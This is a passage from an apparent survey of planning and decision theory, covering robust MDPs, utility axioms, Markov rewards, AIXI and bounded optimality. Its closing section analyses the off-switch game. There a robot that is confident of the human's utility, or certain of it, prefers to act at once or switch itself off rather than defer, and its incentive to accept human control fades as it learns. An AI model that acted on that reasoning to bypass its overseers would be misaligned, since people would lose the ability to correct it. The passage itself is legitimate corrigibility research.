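The limit holds only on average, so some machines will need more repairs than others. If it has to hold every time, the planner must add the remaining allowance to the state. The best policy depends on the starting state. Under the same limit, an owner who starts with a Worn machine should repair with probability 0.15, compared with 0.31 for an owner who starts with a Good one. If the owner who started with a Good machine switched to 0.15 whenever it wore out, the expected discounted number of repairs would be only 0.64, and the total reward would fall from 71.7 to 68.0.

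### Planning for the worst model

An owner with exponential utility already acts much like someone who distrusts the model. The certain equivalent has a second form,

$$C(X) = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[X] + \frac{1}{\lambda} D(Q \,\|\, P) \Big\},$$

where $P$ is the owner's model, $Q$ is any other distribution, and the relative entropy $D$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. With two periods left and λ = 0.5, the minimum for a Good machine is at a wear probability of 0.83 instead of 0.2. The owner behaves as if an opponent could change the probabilities but had to pay for large changes. Rosas and colleagues count this exchange between attitudes to risk and altered probabilities among three dualities in Bellman's equation.

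A *robust MDP* replaces the payment with a hard limit. For each state and action, the modeller specifies a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible transition probabilities, and the planner looks for the policy with the best guaranteed value. By convention, the imagined opponent who picks the worst probabilities is called nature. If nature can choose separately for every state and action, an assumption known as *rectangularity*, the Bellman equation becomes

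$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \Big\}.$$

The update is still a contraction, so the equation has one solution and value iteration finds it.

Suppose the machine's wear probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4. A Good machine is worth more than a Worn one, so the worst case is 0.4. The guaranteed value of a Good machine is then 60.3 instead of 77.1, and that of a Worn one is 49.3. Running a Worn machine once more before repairing it would guarantee only 48.3, so repair stays optimal. This holds until the upper limit reaches 5/9.

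More data can raise the guaranteed value. If 20 of 100 runs caused wear, a rough 95% interval for the probability is 0.12 to 0.28, and the guaranteed value rises to 69.8. But in a problem with 1,000 actions, about fifty of these intervals would miss the true value. Widening them until they all contain their true values means that the worst case assumes worse probabilities for every action.

### When several states share an unknown

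A rectangular model can be far too cautious when the same unknown affects several states. Suppose a coin lands heads with some fixed probability between 0.2 and 0.8. A two-round game pays 10 for heads in the first round and 10 for tails in the second. Whatever the coin's bias, the two expected payments add up to 10. A rectangular model allows the probability of heads to be 0.2 in the first round and 0.8 in the second. Its worst-case expected total is therefore only 2 + 2 = 4, and a player who relied on it would accept a sure 5 instead of playing.

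The rectangular model also gives the player no reason to learn, because nature can choose the coin's bias separately in each state, so a result in one state is no evidence about another. If the coin were the same throughout a long series of rounds, early results would reveal its bias.

Dropping the assumption makes the problem hard, because nature's choice in one state now affects what it can choose in others. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved in 2013 that the general problem is NP-hard, and a small construction shows why. It starts with a logical formula made of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and nature chooses a number $\theta_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable. The process picks a clause at random and passes through three states, one for each part of the clause. For the example clause, it leaves without a reward with probability $\theta_1$ in the first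 state, $1 - \theta_2$ in the second and $\theta_3$ in the third. It yields a reward of 1 only if it gets through all three.

Nature can reduce the expected reward to zero only if some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete, so finding the worst case is hard even in a process with no decisions. A rectangular nature could set every probability of leaving to 1. The worst case would then be zero for every formula, which is easy to compute but wrong for contradictory formulas.

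Under a compromise called *state rectangularity*, nature's choices for different actions in the same state can be linked, but its choices in different states remain separate. The recursion still holds, but the best policy may have to randomise. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example with γ = 1/2 and two possible cases in the starting state. In one, action A leads to a dead end and B to a prize worth 2. In the other, A leads to the prize and B back to the start. Nature picks whichever case is worse for the policy, so always choosing A or always choosing B earns nothing. The best policy chooses A with probability √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and is worth 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Since these numbers are irrational, no linear program with rational data can represent this problem exactly.

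### Running time at a fixed discount factor

Rectangular robust MDPs are easier, but converting one into an ordinary game between the decision maker and nature can produce an enormous game. In an *L∞ uncertainty set*, each transition probability may differ from its estimate by at most a fixed amount. If an action has twenty equally likely next states and the permitted errors are small, nature can raise any ten of the probabilities by the full amount and lower the other ten by the same amount. The set therefore has 184,756 corners, and the standard conversion needs a separate move for each. Asadi and colleagues point out that a 2021 claim of a polynomial-time algorithm overlooked this problem.

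In January 2026, they proved that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for L∞ sets when the discount factor is fixed. Their algorithm finds nature's best reply without listing the corners. It sorts the next states by value and moves as much probability as the set allows from the best states for the owner to the worst. The proof needed a new lemma about the sizes of sums and differences of real numbers. Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, independently found a stronger version soon afterwards.

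The October paper on linear programming representations improved the bound and covered more kinds of uncertainty. With $N$ states and $M$ actions, its bound for L∞ sets is $(M - N + 1)(N^4 + MN)$ operations, up to a constant. For 100 states and 1,000 actions, that is about 9 × 10¹⁰, compared with more than 10¹⁵ under the earlier bound.

Its proof uses the fact that nature's best reply depends only on the order of the state values. The error remaining while the algorithm evaluates a policy is therefore at most a fixed multiple of some difference between two of the true values. $N$ numbers have about $N^2/2$ pairwise differences, but these fall into at most $2N - 3$ ranges between successive powers of two. With a fixed discount factor, the error can stay in each range for only a limited number of rounds.

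The same paper also writes the entire problem as one linear program. The program contains a copy of every round that policy iteration could need (88 for the machine at γ = 0.9), because the values that satisfy the obvious inequalities need not form a convex set. This construction covers any rectangular uncertainty set described by linear inequalities.

In October, no strongly polynomial method was known for that full class. A robust MDP with one state and one action can encode any linear program in its uncertain reward, so such a method would also have solved linear programming in strongly polynomial time, then an open problem. In November, Huiberts described a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Applied to the October linear program, it solves the entire class in strongly polynomial time at any fixed discount factor.

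### Discount factors that are part of the input

The October linear program grows as γ approaches 1. A compact version for all discount factors would also solve parity games in polynomial time. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) solves discounted games without chance in strongly polynomial time for every discount factor, which covers parity games too, so what once seemed a barrier to a compact version no longer is one.

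The polynomial algorithm for stochastic games from November 2026 also gives a polynomial algorithm for robust MDPs whose uncertainty sets have few corners. In the machine problem, the set has two corners, so nature only needs to choose between 0.1 and 0.4. When the sets have exponentially many corners, converting the problem to a game still produces a game that is too large, so removing the barrier does not by itself give an algorithm for these robust MDPs.

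A lemma in Lu and colleagues' paper appears to close this gap, although they don't discuss robust MDPs. It gives an algorithm that works for any update that never increases the largest difference between two guesses. The algorithm finds a point that the update leaves nearly unchanged, in time polynomial in the number of values and the number of correct digits. For contractions, this point is close to the true solution, and the running time depends on γ only through its number of digits. The robust Bellman update is such a contraction, and a planner can compute it with small linear programs. When the sets are defined by linear inequalities with rational numbers, the true values are fractions of limited length, so a close enough approximation determines them exactly. Robust MDPs of this kind can therefore be solved in polynomial time for any discount factor. A month earlier, *A Quasipolynomial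 Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) had given a slower method for the same fixed-point problem.

This argument does not give a strongly polynomial algorithm, because the running time depends on the number of digits. Lu and colleagues have a strongly polynomial method for games with chance, but its exponent roughly doubles with each additional random position. The fixed-point method is also useless in practice, because the number of updates it computes grows as about the sixtieth power of the number of values.

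In robust policy iteration, evaluating each policy exactly requires solving nature's whole problem, so many programs save time by holding nature's last choice fixed. This shortcut can cycle without converging. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, show that a well-known correction from 1991 also fails in a three-state game, where it searches forever for an acceptable step size. Their replacement keeps the shortcut's result only if a limited number of ordinary updates can reduce its error enough, and otherwise takes a step of value iteration. It always converges, and in their experiments it was several orders of magnitude faster than other methods with that guarantee.

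## When preferences can be written as a sum of rewards

Planners who use conditional value-at-risk or limit a second cost don't just maximise an expected total of rewards, which raises the question of which preferences such a total can represent. Decision theorists approach this question by starting with a person's preferences and working out which numbers would reproduce them.

### Utilities and probabilities from preferences

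In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. They used four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** A person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
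- **Independence.** A person who prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, if both lotteries otherwise lead to the same C.

Their theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some utility function ranks every lottery by its expected utility. Only the zero point and the unit of this function are arbitrary, so the best outcome can be given a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The analyst asked the landowner for this probability in the drilling example. By independence, the person is still indifferent when every outcome in a lottery is replaced with its equivalent gamble. Each lottery then reduces to a single probability of the best outcome, which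 equals the lottery's expected utility.

This theorem takes the probabilities as given, but the landowner doesn't have a given probability of oil. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. Suppose the owner would rather bet on oil than on drawing a red ball from an urn with 25 red balls in 100, for the same prize. The owner then considers oil more than 25% likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists Savage's six axioms. One is the *sure-thing principle*, a counterpart of independence, which requires a person comparing two acts to ignore circumstances in which both have the same result. Another requires that the choice of which event to bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize. Together, the axioms yield a unique probability function and a utility function whose expected value ranks all acts.

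### From whole histories to single steps

Both theorems cover sequential problems if each outcome is a whole history, but they then allow a separate utility for every history, even for two that differ in only one step. A machine that starts Good has 786,432 possible histories of states and actions over twenty periods, whereas its MDP needs only three rewards and a discount factor.

The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising an expected total of rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms make this trivially true if the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is then whatever that step adds to the utility of the history so far. A *Markov reward*, which depends only on the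 current step, exists only if preferences satisfy a further axiom.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed one such axiom, *stationarity*, in 1960, for consumption streams that involve no chance. If two streams have the same first period, removing it and moving the rest one period earlier must not change which stream is better. Together with axioms that let each period contribute separately, stationarity leads to a sum with a constant discount factor. Someone who prefers 100 today to 110 tomorrow, but 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days, violates stationarity and will plan to wait for the 110 but take the 100 when the thirty days have passed.

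Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, use a similar axiom for problems with chance. *Memorylessness* requires that preferences between two continuations from a state don't depend on how the person got there. Adding a step $t$ in front of every continuation then leaves their ranking unchanged. Two expected-utility functions with the same ranking can differ only in their zero point and unit, so for every continuation $h$,

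$$u(t \text{ followed by } h) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(h).$$

Each step therefore needs two numbers, a reward $r$ and a positive multiplier $m$ on everything that follows. The multiplier can vary between steps. For example, if a repair takes three periods and γ is 0.9, its multiplier is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The past only adds a constant to the utility and rescales the rest, so it can't change which continuation is best. So if the long-run values exist, some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

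A tourist who returns to the same hotel every evening may prefer the museum after a day at the beach and the beach after a day at the museum. These preferences violate memorylessness if the state records only the hotel, but adding the most recent outing to the state would remove the violation.

A stronger axiom, *additivity*, makes every multiplier equal to 1, so the rewards form a plain sum. Ordinary discounting violates this axiom because a difference between two continuations matters less after a delay. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh can still represent discounting as a chance that the process ends after each step.

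Bowling and colleagues' axiom covers both cases by requiring a multiplier γ(t) between 0 and 1. They state it entirely in terms of preferences. For any continuations $A$ and $B$, and any step $t$, the person must be indifferent between these two lotteries:

| Lottery | With probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) | With probability γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) |
|---|---|---|
| first | $t$ followed by $A$ | $B$ |
| second | $t$ followed by $B$ | $A$ |

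If γ(t) = 1, each lottery is a coin toss between $A$ and $B$, and the person doesn't care which of them the extra step delays. In general, the axiom means that putting $t$ before both $A$ and $B$ multiplies their difference in utility by γ(t). A dispatcher who considers each further hour of a customer's wait 10% worse than the hour before has memoryless preferences, with a multiplier of 1.1, but they violate Bowling and colleagues' axiom.

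Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences can be represented by a Markov reward and a discount for each step if and only if they satisfy this axiom and the original four. The preferences determine the discount. For example, if doing nothing has a utility of 0, one run of a machine 10 and two runs 19, the discount for a run is 19/10 − 1 = 0.9. Changing the discount γ to make an algorithm converge faster therefore also changes the goal.

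Only the unit of the rewards remains arbitrary. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to expressions in a language, and preferences to the meanings of those expressions. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions have the same meaning if they produce the same ranking.

Vassend instead derives a sum from assumptions about causes. If each event in a chain directly affects only the next one, Vassend's rule splits the value of the chain into terms that each involve only two neighbouring events, and a Bellman-type recursion follows. On this view, the tourist's taste for variety may mean that the causal diagram is missing an effect of both days' outings, such as boredom.

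### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

A designer may start with behaviour instead of preferences over histories. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of histories of fixed length. For each type, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

Suppose an agent alternates between two states, whatever it does, and can go left or right in each. The designer accepts "left in the first state, right in the second" and "right in the first, left in the second", but neither of the other two policies. Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be the rewards for left and right in the first state, and $y_L$ and $y_R$ those in the second. A policy that earns $x$ in the first state and $y$ in the second is worth $(x + \gamma y)/(1-\gamma^2)$ when the agent starts in the first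 state.

If "left, right" is optimal, changing its first action can't improve it, so $x_L \ge x_R$. If "right, left" is also optimal, then $x_R \ge x_L$, so the two rewards in the first state are equal. The same argument gives $y_L = y_R$ when γ is above zero, so "left, left" and "right, right" are optimal too.

Allowing the two accepted policies to have different values doesn't help. For any rewards,

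$$V(\text{left, right}) + V(\text{right, left}) = V(\text{left, left}) + V(\text{right, right}),$$

because both sides contain each of the four rewards once, with the same weights. The accepted policies can't both be worth more than both of the others. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to their new axiom: the better action in the second state depends on the action in the first, as with the tourist. If the state included the previous action, a Markov reward could pay for alternating.

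This limit matters only if the designer wants to accept either of the two policies. If "left, right" alone is enough, the designer can assign a reward of 1 to each of its actions and 0 to all others. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that the same method works for any single deterministic policy that depends only on the state.

An exception arises if the designer cares about what the policy would do in a state it never reaches. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, the only acceptable policy stays in the first state forever and specifies a particular action for the second. No reward can distinguish it from a policy that differs only in the second state. The two policies produce identical histories, so Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, which is reasonable if the designer cares only about what happens.

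A more natural example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but no reward that depends only on the current square and move makes all four better than every other policy.

Abel and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that checks whether a suitable reward exists for a known environment and finds one if it does. A policy's value is the sum of each reward multiplied by the policy's discounted visit count, so it is linear in the unknown rewards. A linear program can therefore require every acceptable policy to have a higher value than the unacceptable policies that differ from it in one action. The problem becomes NP-hard if the rewards must come from a fixed finite list. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

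In nearly all of their experiments with small random environments, a Markov reward could express only some of the randomly chosen sets of policies. The proportion fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. So the impossible cases aren't rare, but a random set of policies is unlike a task that someone would want done. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) instead gives exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks, which it describes as especially interesting.

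### Independence and abandoned plans

The owner who had to keep the expected discounted number of repairs at or below 1 violates independence. This owner prefers never repairing to always repairing, because always repairing needs 1.53 repairs and exceeds the limit. But an equal mixture of the two policies needs 0.76 repairs, which meets the limit, and is worth 69.3, compared with 61.4 for never repairing. The owner therefore prefers the mixture to never repairing. This violates independence, which requires the ranking of the two original policies to stay the same when each is mixed equally with never repairing.

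Many people violate independence without any such limit. The French economist Maurice Allais showed this in the 1950s with lotteries like these, where the player draws one of 100 tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer B to A, because B is certain, but prefer C to D. Yet A differs from B exactly as C differs from D, so independence requires that anyone who prefers B to A also prefer D to C.

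Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern choices made before any uncertainty resolves. The standard argument against Allais's preferences turns the lotteries into two games in which the player chooses after some of the uncertainty has resolved. In both games, the organiser first announces whether the ticket number is above 34. If it is, the player gets $2,400 in the first game and nothing in the second. If it isn't, the player in either game chooses between a sure $2,400 and a gamble with 33 chances in 34 of winning $2,500.

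Before the announcement, the player plans to take the sure money in the first game (equivalent to B) and to gamble in the second (equivalent to C). Once the ticket is known to be 34 or below, both games offer the same choice. A player who considers only what can still happen must choose the same way in both, and so abandons the plan in one of them. The player with the worst-half rule abandoned a plan in the same way.

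This can cost the player money. Suppose the player would take the sure money in both games. Before the second game, the player would pay a small fee to replace D with C. If the ticket is 34 or below, the player would then pay again to exchange the gamble for the sure $2,400, ending up with what D offered minus two fees. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, requires that the victim know the whole series of offers in advance, since losing to someone with better information needn't be irrational. He finds convincing arguments of this type for completeness, transitivity and independence, and one for continuity that almost qualifies.

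As Rabinowicz (1995) points out, a player can avoid this by taking future choices into account when planning. Someone who expects to take the sure money won't pay for the gamble, but has to settle for D even though C seems better at the start. This player would therefore pay to remove the later choice.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the assumption that only what can still happen matters. For people with such preferences, a risk they have already faced can still matter after it is over. In Machina's example, a mother with one treat and two children prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. When the first child wins, the second asks for another toss, on the grounds that the mother still prefers a toss. She refuses because the second child has already had a fair chance. In the same way,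 a player can take the sure money in the first game and gamble in the second, because the risks before the choice were different.

Edward McClennen replied in 1990 that a player can be *resolute*, which means adopting the best plan and carrying it out even if someone facing the later choice afresh would choose differently. Gustafsson argues that spelling out this approach in detail makes its problems clear.

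The economist Peter Hammond proved that people who carry out their plans and consider only what can still happen must satisfy independence. The argument therefore depends on requiring people to ignore what can no longer happen, and someone with Allais's preferences has reason to reject that requirement. Rejecting it makes planning harder, because the best action now depends on past risks. The planner must then keep a record of those risks, since working backwards from the current state alone fails.

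A recursion may still hold. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for preferences that depend on the full history. One axiom is that decision-makers always agree with their future selves once they have seen the next state. Under these axioms, the values satisfy a recursion over histories instead of states.

### Incomplete preferences and strict priorities

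Completeness is also open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. A common model of someone who can't make such comparisons uses a set of utility functions. This person rejects an option only if another is at least as good under every function and better under at least one. A planner with such preferences may have to keep several undominated plans for each state instead of a single best value.

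Incomplete preferences can also lead to a bad series of trades. Suppose someone prefers a job in Paris to the same job at slightly lower pay, but can't rank a job in Rome against either. Exchanging the Paris job for the Rome one seems acceptable, and so does exchanging the Rome job for the worse-paid Paris one. Together, these trades leave the person worse off, with the original job at lower pay. The person could remember the first trade and refuse the second, but then the choice would again depend on history.

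Continuity fails when one goal has absolute priority. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that the other three axioms still lead to expected utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers. The lists are ordered *lexicographically*, like words in a dictionary, so each number matters only when all earlier numbers are equal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to MDPs.

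Their main example adds a disaster so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Two numbers are then enough, $u_1$ for safety and $u_2$ for reward. If a safe step with reward $r$ and multiplier γ comes before a future with utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$, the new utilities are

$$u_1^{\text{new}} = u_1, \qquad u_2^{\text{new}} = (1 + u_1)\,r + \gamma\,u_2.$$

Here $u_1$ is minus the probability of disaster, so $1 + u_1$ is the probability that the future stays safe. Rewards collected before a disaster add nothing, so a reward of 10 followed by a future that is safe with probability 0.9 adds only 9.

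Shakerinava and colleagues prove that lexicographic MDPs have a deterministic, stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state. The owner with a limit on repairs had no such guarantee, a difference the paper attributes to independence, which lexicographic preferences satisfy. The proof assumes that each number in the list has a multiplier below 1, but the multiplier for safety here is 1. A planner can handle this case separately by first deleting every action that doesn't give the highest possible probability of staying safe. Any policy that uses only the remaining actions is equally safe, so the planner can then maximise the second number.

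It is unclear whether anyone has such strict priorities. A robot that follows them would choose a route with a 99.0% chance of safety and a reward of 5 over one with a 98.9999% chance and a reward of a million. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that many people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priorities suit only goals that nobody would trade off, which may be uncommon in practice.

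Treating nearly equal probabilities as equal creates a different problem. Suppose a designer ignores differences in safety of up to 0.1 percentage points:

| Route | Chance of safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99.00% | 3 |
| B | 98.94% | 4 |
| C | 98.88% | 5 |

The robot prefers B to A and C to B for their higher rewards, but prefers A to C because A is safer. These preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity, so no utility function can represent them, even one that assigns each option a list of values.

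## Designing an agent as an expected-utility planner

Designs for AI agents often use the planner's three parts: a model, an objective and a search for the best policy. In the problems discussed so far, someone supplied the objective, enough time to calculate, and either a model or a limited set of models. An agent meant to work anywhere may lack all of these.

### Planning over every computable environment

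The most general design of this kind is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. In each cycle $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept $e_k$ consisting of an observation and a reward $r_k$. The state is the entire history of actions and percepts. If the agent knew the environment's probabilities, it could apply Bellman's recursion to these histories.

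AIXI doesn't know them, so it considers every program $q$ that could turn its actions into percepts. A program of $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. If $m$ is the last cycle that counts, AIXI chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big(r_k + \cdots + r_m\big) \sum_{q \,:\, q(a_1 \ldots a_m) = e_1 \ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The alternating maxima and sums are the backward recursion written out in full. The last sum is the total weight of the programs that reproduce the history so far and the imagined future. A program is removed from this sum as soon as it predicts a wrong percept. Ray Solomonoff introduced the weights in the 1960s for predicting sequences. They favour simple explanations because a program that is ten bits longer has about a thousandth of the weight.

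Suppose only two programs still fit the history. One is 20 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever and 0 for the right. The other is 23 bits long and gives 0 for the left lever and 10 for the right. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. In the last cycle, the expected reward is 0.89 for the left lever and 1.11 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right lever. In earlier cycles, the recursion also includes the value of what a pull would reveal, as in Bayes-adaptive planning.

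The design treats the agent and the environment as separate machines, which is wrong for an agent that is part of the world it models.

### Why no computer can run it

Some of the programs in the sum run forever without producing the next percept, and no algorithm can always tell these from slow programs. A computer can therefore only approximate the weights from below, by running more programs for longer.

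*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a program can't always determine AIXI's choices under the original definition, even by improving its approximations forever. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and better approximations may never reveal the tie. The threshold question for POMDPs was undecidable for a similar reason. Leike and Hutter avoid the problem with an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best. A program's guesses about this agent's choices can eventually become correct, although nobody can tell when they have.

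AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) limits the candidate programs to $l$ bits and $t$ steps of computation per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates its own future reward. AIXItl follows the program with the highest estimate among those that provably never overestimate. This takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle. For 100-bit programs, roughly the length of a twelve-letter word, that is over 10³⁰ times $t$.

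### How behaviour depends on the prior

A program's length depends on the programming language, so the choice of language determines the prior. For pure prediction this matters little, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI has no such guarantee. The difference arises because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, while a predictor sees the correct answer even when its prediction was wrong.

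Their *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, such as always pulling the left lever. The prior gives a high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Suppose this environment has ten times the weight of all the others together, and values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The expected value of deviating is then at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so AIXI keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than that from it. Like the slightly pessimistic player who never tried the unknown option, an agent that keeps to the policy never learns that deviating would go unpunished, because the normal and punishing environments look the same until it deviates.

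Other priors cause other failures. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes one that stops AIXItl from acting at all.

These priors are contrived, and nobody has shown that an ordinary programming language produces anything like them. But because they exist, any claim that AIXI performs well needs an assumption about the prior, although Hutter presented the theory as free of adjustable parameters. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), adding exploration through Thompson sampling can alleviate AIXI's failure to converge to optimal behaviour.

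### Utilities other than reward

AIXI maximises the sum of the rewards it receives from the environment. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, December 2025) replaces this sum with a utility function over whole histories. An optimal policy then exists if the utility function is *continuous*, which means that events far enough in the future make an arbitrarily small difference. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ is worth $1 - 1/t$. Waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing is worth nothing.

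The extension must also handle programs that stop producing percepts. One interpretation treats this as the agent's death and assigns a utility to the history up to that point. Another treats it as a gap in the prediction that any continuation could fill, and assumes the worst continuation, as in a robust MDP.

The interpretation can change the best action. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives a reward of 2 but half the time ends the interaction before giving it. Rewards at step $t$ are weighted by $2^{-t}$. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. Always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3 if the end is interpreted as death. If the end is instead interpreted as the worst possible continuation, and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the agent receives 1 at every step from then on, and the risky policy is worth 4/3. The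 two interpretations agree on ordinary reward sums when rewards are never negative and can be zero.

### The value of a computation

All these agents calculate for free, whereas a real agent loses time while it thinks. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each computation as an action with a value of its own. Let $Q(a)$ be the agent's current estimate for action $a$, and $Q_c(a)$ its estimate after computation $c$. The value of the computation is the expected improvement in the choice minus the cost of the delay:

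$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q_c(a)\big] - \max_a Q(a) - \text{cost}(c)$$

Suppose action A is worth 10 and the estimate for B is 8. A longer calculation would reveal whether B is worth 4 or 12, which are equally likely. The agent would choose B half the time, for an average of 11. If the delay reduces utility by 0.4, the calculation has a net value of 0.6. If B could only be worth 7 or 9, the calculation couldn't change the choice, and its net value would be −0.4.

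The formula resembles the one for the value of information, but a computation produces only what already follows from the agent's data. An ideal expected-utility maximiser would know the result without calculating.

Judging computations one at a time can make an agent stop too early. Suppose B's estimate of 8 has two independent parts, each equally likely to add or subtract 1.5, and checking a part reduces utility by 0.1. Neither check alone can raise B above the alternative's value of 10, so each seems wasteful. But an agent that checks the first part, and the second only if the first is favourable, gains 0.25 on average from a better choice and loses 0.15 to checking. Choosing computations is therefore a sequential decision problem too.

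Solving that problem also takes time, so the agent would first have to decide whether solving it is worthwhile, and so on without end. Russell and Wefald stop this regress by using quick, approximate estimates of a computation's value.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Devika Subramanian gave a more fundamental reply in 1995, proposing to judge the agent's program instead of each decision. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that can run on the same machine achieves higher expected utility in the given environments, counting all delays.

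Suppose a calculation lowers utility by 0.4 but improves the choice by 1 in half of all decisions and by nothing in the rest. If a program that never calculates averages 10, one that always calculates averages 10.1. A third program, which gives up 0.1 to find out whether the calculation will help and calculates only when it will, averages 10.2. A further level of deliberation belongs in the program only if it raises this average. The regress of deliberating about deliberation ends because the designer compares the programs before the agent starts work, when thinking doesn't delay the agent's actions. Powell's advice to tune a policy in simulation applies the same idea to a few parameters.

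Finding the best program is usually infeasible, and which program is best can depend on small details of the machine. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a weaker standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would match the best program running on the original machine. Bounded optimality also requires a distribution over environments, so the designer has to choose the prior rather than the agent.

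### An agent that doesn't know its objective

A designer may also be unable to write down the objective, which leaves the agent uncertain about the rewards. In an ordinary MDP, this uncertainty makes no difference if the agent can't learn more, because it can plan with the rewards' expected values. In an *assistance game*, the agent can learn more. A human and a robot both try to maximize the human's utility function, but only the human knows it.

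Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a small game of this kind. A robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off. The plan has utility $U$ for the human, and switching off has utility 0. If the robot's belief about $U$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, acting at once is worth 0. An informed human allows the plan only when $U$ is positive, so deferring is worth

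$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40.$$

This is the landowner's value of perfect information again, with the human as the clairvoyant. The result assumes that the robot values only the human's utility $U$ and is uncertain about it, that the human knows $U$ and chooses accordingly, and that asking does not itself lower utility. The table shows how the advantage changes with the robot's confidence when the variance stays at 1. The last column is for a human who makes the wrong choice with a fixed probability.

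| Mean of $U$ | Act at once | Defer to an informed human | Error rate above which the robot should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 7% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.01 | 0.4% |

At a mean of 1, a penalty of 0.1 for asking is also enough to make the robot act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes act alone. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error.

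The robot's incentive to defer also disappears as it learns. Once it is certain of $U$, it gains nothing from asking, even if it is wrong, so the game doesn't protect against mistaken certainty. The game does support keeping an off switch while the robot is still uncertain and its model of the human is roughly right.

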